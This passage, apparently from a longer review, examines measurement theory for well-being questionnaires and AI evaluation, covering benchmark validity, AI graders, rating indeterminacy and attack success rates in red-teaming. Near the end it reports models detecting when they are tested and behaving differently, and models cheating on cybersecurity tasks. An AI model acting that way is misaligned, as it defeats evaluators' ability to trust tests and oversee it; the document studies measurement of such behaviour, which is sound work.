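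Larroulet Philippi, in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, describes some psychometricians who admit that their present scales may only rank people, but who expect some of them to develop as thermometers did. Michell replies that the success with temperature doesn't show that every property with degrees is a quantity. Michell's example is functional independence in old age, which one scale assesses by twelve abilities, from climbing stairs to bowel control. Michell thinks independence is just this set of abilities, and that no unit could measure both the loss of the ability to climb stairs and the loss of the ability to bathe, because they differ in kind.

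Larroulet Philippi points out that this definition often doesn't even let us rank people. If one person can climb stairs but not bathe, and another can bathe but not climb stairs, neither is more independent than the other. Psychometricians can avoid both problems by defining independence as an underlying condition that causes people to have or lose these abilities, but they would then have to show that such a condition exists. Whether functional independence could be a quantity therefore depends partly on how people define it.

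Cupples (2018), in *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task*, argues that the comparison between quality of life and temperature is limited. Iteration eventually gave temperature a standard meaning and definite values, but in Cupples's view it can't do the same for quality of life, because people in new circumstances can always ask new questions about what makes a life good.

### Does a well-being questionnaire measure well-being?

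A definition of well-being is partly a claim about what is good for people, so it involves values as well as facts. Alexandrova and Haybron argue that psychologists who validate well-being questionnaires mostly avoid the question of values.

They accept construct validation in principle. On their account, a good questionnaire starts from a plausible theory of the construct, draws answers that reflect the construct, and produces scores that fit what else researchers know about it. They compare this favourably with the way physicists developed temperature. But they complain that, in practice, psychologists rely on statistics and neglect the theory.

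Rival well-being questionnaires can therefore all pass tests of construct validity. Some ask people to judge their lives as a whole, and others ask how people have been feeling. Some researchers prefer life judgements because they correlate more strongly with income, good government and freedom. But in data from a global survey, the psychologist Ed Diener and colleagues found that feelings correlated more strongly with having friends to count on, being treated with respect and choosing how to spend one's time. Both patterns are plausible. If well-being consists of pleasant feelings, it may not depend much on income, and a questionnaire that shows a weak link would be right. The correlations can't show which questionnaire is better unless someone first says which things ought to matter most.

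Statistics can also lead psychologists to ask about the wrong feelings. The twenty items on the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS) include "attentive", "alert" and "strong", but not joy, serenity, sadness or stress. Its developers used factor analysis to cut a long list of English mood words down to a short one that gave nearly the same results. That justifies leaving moods out only if they always rise and fall with the ones that remain. A nurse who drinks strong coffee before a night shift may become more alert and attentive without becoming any happier.

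Alexandrova and Haybron would add a condition, normative validity, which requires a measure to respect what is important about the construct. They want papers that validate questionnaires to discuss this at least briefly. If the construct isn't important under any theory of well-being, that should count against the measure.

Psychologists could reply that life judgements and feelings are different constructs, so it isn't surprising that the scores differ. Alexandrova and Haybron answer that people use both kinds of questionnaire as general measures of well-being. This is a good answer to a government that reports either score as "well-being", but not to a psychologist who claims only to have measured life satisfaction.

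Another reply is that psychologists have no training in ethics and are safer with statistics. But whoever picks the twenty moods has already taken a position on which moods matter, whether or not the paper discusses it. In a later essay, *Is Well-being a Number?*, Alexandrova complains that psychologists test well-being questionnaires mostly against similar questionnaires, which hides these value judgements. Such testing also resembles Fahrenheit's experiment with far too heavy a vessel, since the results mainly reflect what the researchers put in.

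The most serious difficulty is that philosophers disagree about well-being too. Someone who thinks it consists of pleasure will approve of a questionnaire about feelings, and someone who thinks it consists of life satisfaction will approve of one about how people judge their lives. Requiring normative validity would therefore exclude few popular measures. Some sceptics would also say that no evidence about how people feel or behave could establish what is good for them. Alexandrova and Haybron concede that the question is hard, and that they have illustrated a risk without showing how common it is. Their proposal is still worth adopting, because readers can disagree with a stated reason for leaving out joy but may not notice the omission if no reason is given.

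### What can a sharper definition lose?

A metrologist would first suggest defining "well-being" in more detail. Suppose a city can afford either to raise its cleaners' pay or to give them more control over their shifts. In invented figures on a ten-point scale, higher pay would raise the cleaners' life judgements by 0.4 points and their feelings by 0.1, while control over shifts would raise their life judgements by 0.1 and their feelings by 0.4. If "well-being" can mean either, the effect of higher pay is 0.4 or 0.1, and its definitional uncertainty is 0.15 when both meanings get equal weight. Choosing either definition removes this uncertainty, but higher pay is the better option if well-being means life judgements, and control over shifts is better if it means feelings.

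In each case the city knows exactly what it has measured, but this doesn't help it work out which policy would make the cleaners better off. A detailed definition was more useful for the steel sheet because the buyer needed the sheet to fit a slot, and anyone who knew that could work out that the greatest thickness mattered. Two members of the city council could agree on every effect of both policies and still disagree about which to choose. People can disagree in the same way about what makes a chatbot's answer harmful, and anyone who adds detail to the definition in such cases is taking a side.

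The city may have to pick one anyway, and some choices are easier to defend than others, since few theories of well-being would rank alertness above joy. But if the city picks life judgements, it should report that life judgements rose by 0.4 points, not that well-being did, so that people who care more about feelings know to ask for the other figure.

A definition can also become so precise that it leaves out what people cared about. Bradburn and colleagues distinguish "pinpoint" concepts, such as age, from concepts such as poverty, health and disability, which the philosopher Otto Neurath called *Ballungen*, after the German word for a congested urban area with no clear edge. The things covered by a concept of this second kind resemble one another in various ways, but they may not all share any single feature. Scientists often pick one part of the cluster and define it exactly. For example,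 epidemiologists define race by the region a person's ancestors came from, and geneticists by sets of genetic variants. Each definition may suit its field, but results about race under one definition don't carry over to the other.

Clinicians wrote some questionnaires about living with epilepsy that asked about physical functioning, employment and seizure frequency. Bioethics Today's *Understanding Patients’ Voices*, on McClimans's work, reports that people with epilepsy were more concerned about stigma and privacy. If the clinicians had defined quality of life by their own three topics, the definition could have been perfectly precise and the questionnaire could have covered all of it. To find out that stigma and privacy were missing, a metrologist or a psychometrician would have had to ask patients, because comparing the questionnaire with the definition would have revealed no fault.

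The scientific definition of temperature also left out part of what people originally cared about, which was how warm things felt. That depends on humidity and wind as well. Physicists could accept the loss because their narrower property turned out to obey exact laws, and anyone who wants to know how cold it feels outside can account for the wind separately. Nobody has yet found comparably exact laws for life satisfaction, so a narrow definition of well-being offers less in return for what it omits.

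An alternative is to report the parts separately in a table. This preserves more of what people mean by health, but it rarely produces a ranking. Healthy People 2020, an American public health programme, had 26 leading indicators, up from 10 in the previous version. If the indicators were independent and two populations were equally likely to lead on each, the chance that one population would lead on all 10 would be 1 in 512. With 26 indicators, it would be about 1 in 34 million. Real indicators tend to be correlated, which makes it more likely that one population leads on all of them, but mixed results are still common.

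Researchers can combine the indicators into an index, but they have to choose weights, which brings back the disagreement about what matters. Bradburn and colleagues think that when several European countries have mixed results, there is often no fact about which has the healthiest population. If they are right, an index that ranks all of these countries is more precise than the thing it is supposed to measure.

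## How have the two frameworks entered AI evaluation?

Researchers usually evaluate AI models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as exam questions or requests for dangerous advice, with a rule for scoring the answers. In 2019, one paper used ideas about measurement from the social sciences, including psychometrics, to examine the fairness of software used to judge people. Another paper that year applied metrology to benchmarks.

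### From fairness to demeaning text

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) wrote about software that helps institutions make decisions about people, often by estimating a construct such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending. COMPAS, a program used in American courts, counts any new arrest within two years as reoffending. Arrests are easy to record, but they depend partly on where the police patrol, so the score may predict the wrong thing.

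Jacobs and Wallach want researchers to keep a construct separate from its operationalisation, the procedure that turns it into numbers. Their simplest example is a person's height. Whoever measures it has to decide whether hair and shoes count, and for a wheelchair user the sitting height may matter more. In an invented case, suppose someone is 170 cm tall without hair or shoes, and hair adds 2 cm and shoes add 3 cm. The right answer could be as low as 170 cm or as high as 175 cm, depending on what counts. A metrologist would call this definitional uncertainty, while Jacobs and Wallach call the choice of what to count an assumption that researchers should state and test.

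Jacobs and Wallach explain a dispute about fairness in the same way. They argue that researchers who seemed to disagree about which formula best captured a fair algorithm really disagreed about what fairness is. That is a question of values, and expressing it in mathematics makes it harder for the people the software affects to take part in the debate.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, focus more on prediction. Nobody can test a chatbot on every task its users will think of, so they propose measuring a few constructs, such as spatial reasoning, that affect many tasks. They cite an analysis of 29 language models in which three constructs explained much of the variation across 27 tasks. But they warn against giving models personality questionnaires written for humans, because reversing the order of the questions can change a model's answers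 substantially. They also suggest that clinical reasoning and communication scores could predict how well a model would do as a medical assistant, but these abilities may not be related to good practice in a model as they are in a doctor.

### Four levels of measurement

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluating generative AI is a social science measurement challenge. They adapt a political science framework with four levels: a background concept, a systematised concept, measurement instruments and measurements. Their main example is measuring how much demeaning text about social groups a chatbot produces.

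The background concept includes everything people might mean by demeaning text, about any group. To turn this into a systematised concept, the evaluators first choose particular groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then use research on language to list observable signs, such as comparing a group to an animal, an object or a disease. They also decide to combine the signs by adding up all their occurrences.

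The instrument consists of the annotators and their written guidelines, or a program that does the same job. The evaluators choose whether to hire linguists, members of the groups concerned or cheaper online workers, then test the guidelines in a pilot study. The measurements are the annotators' counts from actual outputs.

Suppose a chatbot writes: "Staff over 60 are dinosaurs and part of the furniture. Our disabled colleagues are inspirational." Using the signs above, the count is 2. Wallach and colleagues note that disabled people might want the list to include being called "inspirational", which would make the count 3. An annotator who reports 2 and one who reports 3 could both be right until the list is settled, after which one of them is wrong. Settling the list therefore serves the same purpose as defining a measurand, because it determines what a correct count would be before anyone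 counts.

The result also depends on which outputs the annotators read. A chatbot might demean someone in 2 out of 1,000 ordinary conversations, but in 300 out of 1,000 where users are trying to provoke it. Wallach and colleagues tell evaluators to specify which outputs they mean, but treat this as a step outside the four levels, since social scientists often start with a given set of data. A metrologist would include the choice of outputs in the definition, like the words "at 20 degrees" for the steel sheet.

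The framework also helps to locate faults. If annotators and a program get different counts using the same systematised concept, at least one instrument is faulty, but if they use different concepts, both instruments may be sound.

Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Two popular benchmarks for stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, give only broad definitions of a stereotype and rely on online workers to interpret them. Workers may disagree about whether a true generalisation about a group can be a stereotype. Tests of whether a model repeats its training data have the same problem. A model that reproduces a passage of 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) passes a test that counts only passages of at least 50 tokens, but fails one with a minimum of 30.

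Wallach and colleagues treat an unsettled definition as a validity problem, so they can ask whether a definition leaves out something important, which a metrologist's uncertainty budget can't show. But their framework gives no estimate of how much the score would change under another reasonable definition. When a pilot study reveals an ambiguity, the evaluators rewrite the guidelines and report one count. In the example above, readers would see a 2 or a 3 and might never learn that the other was possible.

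### What 445 benchmarks define and validate

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how far the creators of language-model benchmarks follow such advice. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. They searched the titles and abstracts for "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189. They used a small language model, GPT-4o mini, to reduce these to 522, from which 29 expert reviewers chose 445. In a check on 50 articles, the model had wrongly excluded one of the nine that belonged in the review.

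A reviewer read each article and answered a fixed list of questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its authors' claims.

| What the reviewers found | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| A concept whose definition is contested | About half |
| Evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| A comparison with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
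| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

About a fifth of the articles gave no definition, and nearly half offered no evidence of validity. Of the articles with a definition, about half dealt with contested concepts. Bean and colleagues give 47.8 per cent in their text, but their published tallies suggest slightly more than half. They name "harmlessness" as a typical contested concept.

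Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, to show why the definition matters. Its creators say the problems require both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. If the benchmark measures the ability to solve such problems, a model that misreads one should lose the mark. But if it measures logical reasoning, reading is an influence property and the model loses the mark for the wrong reason. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but want more clarity when people use it to make claims about reasoning.

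The review's own coding has a measurement problem. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 articles. They agreed only 54 per cent of the time on whether an article defined what it measured, 49 per cent on whether the concept was contested and 54 per cent on whether there was evidence of validity. If two people each answered "yes" at random 78 per cent of the time, they would agree on about 66 per cent of articles (0.78² + 0.22²). The sample is small, but there is no sign in it that the reviewers shared an idea of what counts as a definition.

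Carelessness may explain some of the disagreement, but the question was also loose. Reviewers had to judge whether an article "explicitly defined" its target, and the question didn't specify how much detail a definition needs. The GSM8K article describes its problems as useful for probing "informal reasoning", which one reviewer might accept as a definition and another might not. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that low agreement points to questions that need better definitions. The percentages are therefore rough, though a stricter codebook would probably still show that most benchmarks had something to fix.

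Bean and colleagues first recommend that a benchmark's creators define the target precisely and state what the definition leaves out. If a term has several meanings, the creators should choose one. This would reduce the definitional uncertainty of each benchmark, but two benchmarks for "reasoning" could still measure different properties, as the two drug trials did with quality of life. Bean and colleagues therefore also ask creators to compare their results with those of similar benchmarks.

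Psychometric ideas have since spread to other kinds of evaluation. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to AI graders, language models that score other models' answers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies Messick's two faults to trials of whether AI makes people better at their work. A trial may test only the part of a job that AI makes easier, or give higher scores to reports that AI has only made longer.

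In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) use the review in an argument about the power that benchmarks give large companies. They conclude that many benchmarks are largely useless because they lack validity or evidence for it. That goes too far, because a benchmark can be valid before anyone has validated it, as thermometers were. Missing evidence is a reason to be cautious about a score, but it doesn't prove that the score is wrong.

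### Benchmarks as instruments

Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019), in *Metrology for AI*, treat a benchmark as an instrument, like a micrometer. They criticize AI researchers for ranking systems without checking whether the benchmark is precise enough to tell the systems apart. Their example is WS353, a list of 353 word pairs that people rated for similarity from 0 to 10. Researchers had tested programs on it by comparing each program's ranking of the pairs with the average human ranking.

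The human ratings of a pair typically had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. Four programs seemed clearly ranked by their correlations with the average ratings, which ranged from 0.74 to 0.84. When Welty and colleagues compared the programs with the 13 raters one at a time, the correlations varied so much from rater to rater that no difference between programs was statistically significant. Their test was probably too strict, because it appears to assume that each program had a separate group of raters, when the same people's ratings were used for all four. The programs also kept the same order on two new sets of ratings, even though all their scores fell.

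Welty and colleagues include the idea behind definitional uncertainty but don't use the term. They repeat the metrologists' principle that a definition always lacks some detail, so a set of true values is consistent with it. But they then measure two other properties, precision and resolution (the smallest difference an instrument can detect). They add that metrology has no concept of validity and suggest borrowing one from psychometrics.

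Some of what Welty and colleagues count as imprecision may come from a loose definition of "similarity". A keyboard is not much like a computer but is closely connected with one, so the pair could deserve a low or a high rating depending on what the word means. The definition also left out the date. The average rating for "Arafat" and "peace" was 6.73 in the original data and 1.19 in the new ratings that Welty and colleagues collected. If the measurand were similarity as people saw it in a given year, both averages could be right.

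Later calls for metrology have also focused on errors and standards. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends metrology as a foundation for estimating uncertainty from random and systematic error. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of an international meeting of researchers, companies and governments, has a section on metrology for assessing AI risks. It criticises current methods for lacking standardisation, repeatability and precision. The section also names three kinds of validity, which come from the social sciences rather than metrology: whether a test measures real ability and not test-taking tricks, whether its results apply outside the test, and whether it captures abstract concepts such as deception.

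The section's stated hope is that better metrology will reduce uncertainty, so that developers need smaller safety margins. But as with the steel sheet, more precise tests would help little if most of the uncertainty came from a loose definition, here of "dangerous". According to a separate chapter of the same document, on designing AI systems, it is hard to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour because some laboratory instructions have both harmless and harmful uses. The chapter covers this as a problem for developers, but anyone who scores a model's answers has to draw the same line.

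The following year's edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), no longer has a separate section on metrology. It cites the review of 445 benchmarks and asks evaluators to report the task, the criteria for success and the assumptions that connect a model's behaviour with a risk. This comes close to asking for a definition of the measurand. It also warns that some models now detect when they are being tested and behave differently. The effective property is then the model's behaviour under test, while the intended property is its behaviour in ordinary use, and a more detailed definition of "safe" would not remove the difference between them.

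### Dividing the work between the two fields

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes using both metrology and psychometrics. Perrier divides an AI system into five layers, from chips and electricity at the bottom to cooperation and human values at the top. Metrology mainly supplies methods for the hardware, where engineers already have calibrated instruments, and psychometrics supplies methods for behaviour.

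Perrier also wants researchers to show that a property can have a scale before they put numbers on it. Suppose one model counts as more capable than another if it does better on most of three tasks. Model A comes first on task 1, last on task 2 and second on task 3. Model B comes second, first and last, and model C comes last, second and first. A beats B on two tasks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. No single score can represent this cycle, however carefully anyone runs the tests. The researchers would have to define capability in another way or report the tasks separately.

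This is a useful check, but the division by layers gives metrology too small a role. Perrier describes AI attributes such as fairness and alignment as partly ill-defined, which is the kind of fault definitional uncertainty covers. Hardware measurements can have this fault too. An engineer can measure electricity with a calibrated meter and still not know whether "the energy used by a query" includes cooling the building. Psychometric questions also apply to the meter, since it may be recording power used by other programs on the same machine.

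Some papers from 2026 bring the two approaches closer together. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) offers a mathematical model of how faults can compound across the stages of an automated evaluation, because earlier work had mostly treated validity qualitatively. The model somewhat resembles an uncertainty budget, though its concepts come from psychometrics. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) is about researchers who use AI to measure other things, such as how often newspapers express uncertainty about economic policy. It advises them to commit to a rubric that specifies what counts and which edge cases don't. Replacing word counts with a language model may change only the instrument, but deciding to include only federal policy changes the measurand.

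AI evaluations that name definitional uncertainty and estimate its size are still hard to find. National measurement institutes could help, since they have long experience with loosely defined quantities. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) already works on the statistics of benchmark scores. *Titanic overconfidence* (2026), a paper on chip manufacturing, describes how such institutes try to agree on a definition before they compare physical measurements. For example, the width of a line on a chip could mean its width at the top, its width at the bottom or some average. Two AI laboratories that wanted to compare how often their models give harmful answers would also need to agree on a definition, including whether to assume the likely reader or the worst one when judging harm.

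## Why do harmfulness scores for the same AI model differ?

A harmfulness score is usually the percentage of a model's answers that a grader marks as harmful. Two laboratories can get different percentages for the same model because of noise, because a grader reacts to the wrong thing, or because their definition of "harmful" doesn't settle whether some answers count. More than one of these faults can affect the same score.

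Noise is the easiest cause to detect. A model may answer the same request differently each time, and a grader may score the same answer differently each time. Many evaluators now use AI graders instead of people. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that AI graders' scores were inconsistent from one run to the next and, in the worst cases, almost arbitrary.

The choice of requests adds more noise. If a model gives harmful answers to 20 per cent of all requests of a certain kind, the result from a random sample of 100 has a standard error of four percentage points (√(0.2 × 0.8/100)). One laboratory could easily report 16 per cent and another 24. With 10,000 requests the standard error would be 0.4 points, but a larger sample wouldn't remove a difference caused by the laboratories disagreeing about what to count as harmful.

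### When more than one rating is correct

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study cases where a careful rater can consider more than one rating of the same answer correct. They call this rating indeterminacy. The chatbot's answer about household cleaners is an example, because the rubric allowed both "harmful" and "harmless".

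An earlier paper, *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (2024), distinguishes two causes. A request is ambiguous if it doesn't give enough context to show what the speaker intended, and a concept is vague if it is poorly defined. Telling the graders that a worried parent had asked about the cleaners would remove the ambiguity, but "harmful" would still be vague because the rubric doesn't specify how much risk to other people makes an answer harmful.

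Most rating tasks hide this problem because they use forced choice, where raters must pick exactly one rating. Guerdan and colleagues prefer to let raters tick every rating they consider reasonable. Suppose 100 people rate the answer about cleaners. Twenty think only "harmful" is correct, thirty think only "harmless" is correct, and fifty would accept either. If they can tick both, 70 per cent tick "harmful". Under forced choice, the result depends on which rating the fifty pick. If one in five of them picks "harmful", the total is 30 per cent, and if four in five do, it is 60 per cent.

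Guerdan and colleagues express this as

O = F(Eθ).

θ lists the proportions of raters who, on careful reflection, would accept each combination of ratings (20, 30 and 50 per cent in the example). E describes careless mistakes, F describes how people choose when they have to pick one rating, and O is the result under forced choice. The formula separates noise (E) from real differences in how people understand the task (θ). The paper proves that nobody can work back from O to θ when raters have to pick one rating even if they would accept both, and this holds even if no rater makes a mistake. A result of 30 per cent "harmful" could come from the group in the example, or from a group in which 30 per cent were sure of "harmful" and 70 per cent were sure of "harmless". Adding a "maybe" option solves this if raters use it whenever both ratings are reasonable.

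Forced choice can also make a bad AI grader look better than a good one. Evaluators normally choose a grader by checking how often it agrees with people. In the invented example below, people and two AI graders have rated 100 answers.

| Answers | People's forced choice | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 that are clearly harmless | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| 20 that are clearly harmful | Harmful | Harmful | Harmless |
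| 40 for which people would accept either | Harmless | Harmful | Harmless |
| Agreement with people's forced choices | | 60% | 80% |
| Ratings that people would accept | | 100% | 80% |

When people must pick one rating for each answer, Grader B scores higher than Grader A, even though A makes no mistakes and B calls every answer harmless, including the clearly harmful ones. B scores higher because it happens to match people's picks on answers that could reasonably be rated either way. If people could tick both ratings, evaluators would see that A is better.

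Guerdan and colleagues compared the two approaches on 11 real rating tasks, with nine commercial language models as graders. Validation by forced choice sometimes selected a grader that performed worse than the one selected by multiple-answer ratings, by 31 per cent in the worst case.

A case study in the first version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) shows how much can depend on what forced choice leaves out. It uses Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments that people rated for toxicity. The published data combine the people who answered "not toxic" with those who answered "hard to say". Nobody knows how many people in this group would also have accepted "toxic", so Guerdan and colleagues tried several assumptions. They then checked how often each AI grader would make the same decision as people about whether to block a comment. The table gives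 the results for two of the five graders.

| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 10% | 66% | 26% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

The usual measure, agreement with people's most common forced choice, selected Claude in every row. But Mistral Small makes better decisions if the share is 30 per cent or more. Its perfect score is suspicious because the figures would fit a grader that marked nearly every comment as toxic. In that case, the proportion of comments that people count as toxic would have risen from 6 to 100 per cent. If so, the case study gives little reason to think Mistral Small is a good grader, and is strong evidence that the definition of "toxic" was too loose for anyone to tell.

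In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues also compared the effects of loose definitions and human raters' mistakes. Mistakes usually affected the choice of AI grader less than forced choice did, partly because evaluators compare every grader with the same mistaken ratings. Mistakes had a larger effect on estimates of how common toxic answers were. Collecting three ratings per answer instead of one improved the choice of grader more than anything else they tried. But when raters could mark open cases as open, one rating per answer was as useful as three.

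People also disagree in patterns that carelessness would not produce. For the DICES dataset, Aroyo and colleagues (2023) had more than a hundred people rate the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, so that researchers could compare raters of different ages, genders and ethnicities. Later analyses found that ratings differed systematically between such groups.

A pattern in the disagreement between raters shows that it isn't all noise, but not which of the other faults is responsible. Suppose older raters mark a conversation as unsafe more often than younger ones. If it contains an old slur that younger raters don't recognise, they have missed something the rubric covers, and would agree with the older raters if someone explained the word. If everyone recognises the slur but the groups disagree about whether quoting it is harmful, the rubric's definition of harm is unsettled. A majority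 vote would hide the disagreement in both cases, and the result would depend on how many older raters the evaluators had hired.

### When graders react to the wrong thing

Some researchers grade answers with a program that searches for certain phrases, such as those models use to refuse a request. Such a program could count an answer that opens with "I'm sorry to hear that" and then gives dangerous advice as a refusal. It could also count nonsense that contains no apology as harmful.

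AI graders are less crude but have related faults. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) collects several examples from other studies. Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, had a distinctive way of answering safely that two graders often mistook for harmful behaviour. They rarely made this mistake with other models. In another study, models that wrote longer answers tended to get lower harmfulness scores, perhaps because the graders' mistakes depended on length. Language models also tend to favour their own answers when grading.

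These faults matter most when they affect some models more than others. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models have the same true rate of harmful answers, 50 per cent, and the grader is right about 80 per cent of each model's answers. The measured rates are nevertheless 46 and 60 per cent. The difference comes from the kinds of mistake the grader makes, which we can work out from their figures:

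| Out of 100 answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 50 | 50 |
| Harmful answers that the grader catches | 38 | 45 |
| Harmless answers that the grader marks as harmful | 8 | 15 |
| Measured harmfulness | 46% | 60% |

In general, if the grader catches a proportion *t* of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a proportion *f* of the harmless ones, a model with a true rate of α will on average get a measured rate of

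*t*α + *f*(1 − α).

An evaluator who knows *t* and *f* for each model can reverse the calculation. For model A, *t* is 38/50, or 0.76, and *f* is 8/50, or 0.16. The corrected rate is (0.46 − 0.16)/(0.76 − 0.16), which is 50 per cent. The same correction gives 50 per cent for model B. The correction works only if the evaluator measures the grader's mistakes separately for each model, which Chouldechova and colleagues say researchers rarely do.

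The correction also requires a set of answers with known correct ratings. If the rubric allows either rating for some of them, there is no fact about whether the grader rated those correctly, so *t* and *f* have no definite values. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore warn readers to be cautious about even published figures for graders' accuracy. An evaluator has to settle the definition before fixing the grader, or at least set aside the answers that could be rated either way.

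A whole benchmark can also measure the wrong thing. Ren and colleagues argued in *Safetywashing* (2024) that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. A developer could then report progress on safety after merely making a model more capable.

A more capable model can also get a worse harmfulness score. A weak model that agrees to write dangerous instructions may get them wrong, and a grader who asks whether the answer would help anyone will mark it as harmless. If the evaluators want to measure how willing the model is to help with harm, its incompetence is an influence property that has distorted the score. But incompetence does make the model less dangerous, so it matters if they want to measure how much harm the answers could do. A correlation with capability is therefore a reason to check how the benchmark defines harmfulness, but doesn't by itself prove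 that the benchmark measures the wrong thing.

More recent results suggest that some safety scores depend on much more than capability. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, checked how often five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. *最新安全评估报告*, by the Chinese journalist 茄子 (2026), gives rates of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 11.4 for GPT-5.5, 12.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 for Claude Mythos Preview. The rate didn't steadily rise or fall from one OpenAI model to the next. According to AISI, cheating depends largely on how developers train a model, not just on how capable it is.

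Rankings can also change from one safety test to another. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 and publishes results from 17 benchmarks there. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven best models on the cheating test, but that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting instructions hidden in material they were reading. If both tests mainly measured general capability, their rankings should be more alike.

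### Can we compare attack success rates?

Companies and researchers also test a model's safeguards by trying to make it misbehave. They often report an attack success rate, roughly how often they succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues ask when a difference between two such rates is evidence that one model is safer than another, or that one attack method is more effective.

They answer that the rates must estimate quantities worth comparing and must be valid measurements of those quantities. In their example of a medical trial, comparing the proportion of patients alive two years after a new treatment with the proportion alive three years after an old one would be worthless, however many patients took part. To avoid the same mistake with AI, they build on Wallach and colleagues' framework and ask researchers to specify what counts as success, which harmful requests they care about, and under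 what conditions people make the attempts.

Scores can differ widely just because researchers collect different numbers of answers. They usually start with a list of harmful requests and report the percentage that got at least one harmful answer, but they may collect one answer to each request or hundreds. In one published comparison, a new method of eliciting harmful answers had a success rate of 89 per cent and an older one 31 per cent. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the researchers had 392 answers to choose from for each request with the new method, but only one with the old method. If each answer independently has a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98 per cent.

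We can't work out how many requests will get at least one harmful answer over repeated attempts from the rate for single answers alone. Suppose 20 per cent of a model's individual answers to 100 requests are harmful. The model might always give a harmful answer to 20 of the requests and never to the other 80. If researchers then collect 49 answers to each request and count the request as a success if any answer is harmful, the rate is still 20 per cent. But if the model has a 20 per cent chance of giving a harmful answer each time it responds to any of the requests, the rate is almost 100 per cent.

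Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect in experiments with Llama 2, an older Meta model. They collected 49 answers to each of 100 requests under each of 49 settings. About 20 per cent of single answers were harmful under most settings, but the percentage of requests with at least one harmful answer varied much more. In a separate set of 160 requests, 83 per cent got at least one harmful answer in 50. An earlier study of the same model and requests had reported 31 per cent, using one answer per request and a different grader.

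Both counting rules are valid, but they serve different purposes. A company that wants to know what ordinary users will see should count single answers, since most people ask a question once, while a company worried about a determined criminal should count repeated attempts, because the criminal needs only one success. Two laboratories that choose different rules have therefore measured different properties of the same model.

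In Gray Swan's public competitions, people try to break models' safeguards, and the success rate can differ greatly depending on whether it is calculated per message or per person. In one set of results, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and broke a safeguard 157,308 times, a success rate of 2.8 per cent per message. But 1,179 of the people succeeded at least once, a rate of 26 per cent per person. On average each person sent more than 1,200 messages, so almost everyone would have succeeded if every message had had the same 2.8 per cent chance. Skill, persistence and the choice of model evidently made a large difference, and neither rate can be assumed to hold for a different group of people.

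The choice of requests can also make a score unreliable. The 160 requests were written for a study, with ten for each of 16 categories of behaviour that AI companies prohibit. Models complied with 31 to 52 per cent of them at the first attempt, and with 80 to 94 per cent in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were innocent. One in the adult content category, for example, asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, which a model can answer without violating any reasonable reading of the companies' policies.

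In the category of political activities, they judged that answering one of the ten requests would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. If a model answered all ten, the study would give it an attack success rate of 100 per cent. Twenty points of that would come from the two clearly permitted requests, which are construct-irrelevant and should not be on the list. Between one and eight of the ten answers would break the policy, or 10 to 80 per cent, depending on how someone reads it. Replacing the two permitted requests would fix the first problem, but the uncertainty about the seven borderline ones would remain until OpenAI clarified its policy or the researchers chose an interpretation.

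Chouldechova and colleagues want researchers to define success precisely, but warn that precision isn't enough. A researcher could define undesirable behaviour as any answer that contains the word "hibiscus". Everyone would agree on the score, but it would have nothing to do with safety.

They represent the true definition of success as a function that gives every answer a 1 or a 0, and treat the grader as an imperfect imitation of it. This works for the innocent requests, but it works for the seven borderline ones only if someone has already decided how to classify them. Guerdan and colleagues' multiple-answer ratings could fill this gap because they record which cases are open to interpretation. An evaluator could then report the share of answers that everyone considers harmful and the share that someone could reasonably consider harmful.

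These criticisms don't apply to every attempt to break a model. Many testers only look for examples of bad behaviour so that a company can fix it. One dangerous answer is enough to show that a problem exists, whatever the counting rule.

### What counts as cheating?

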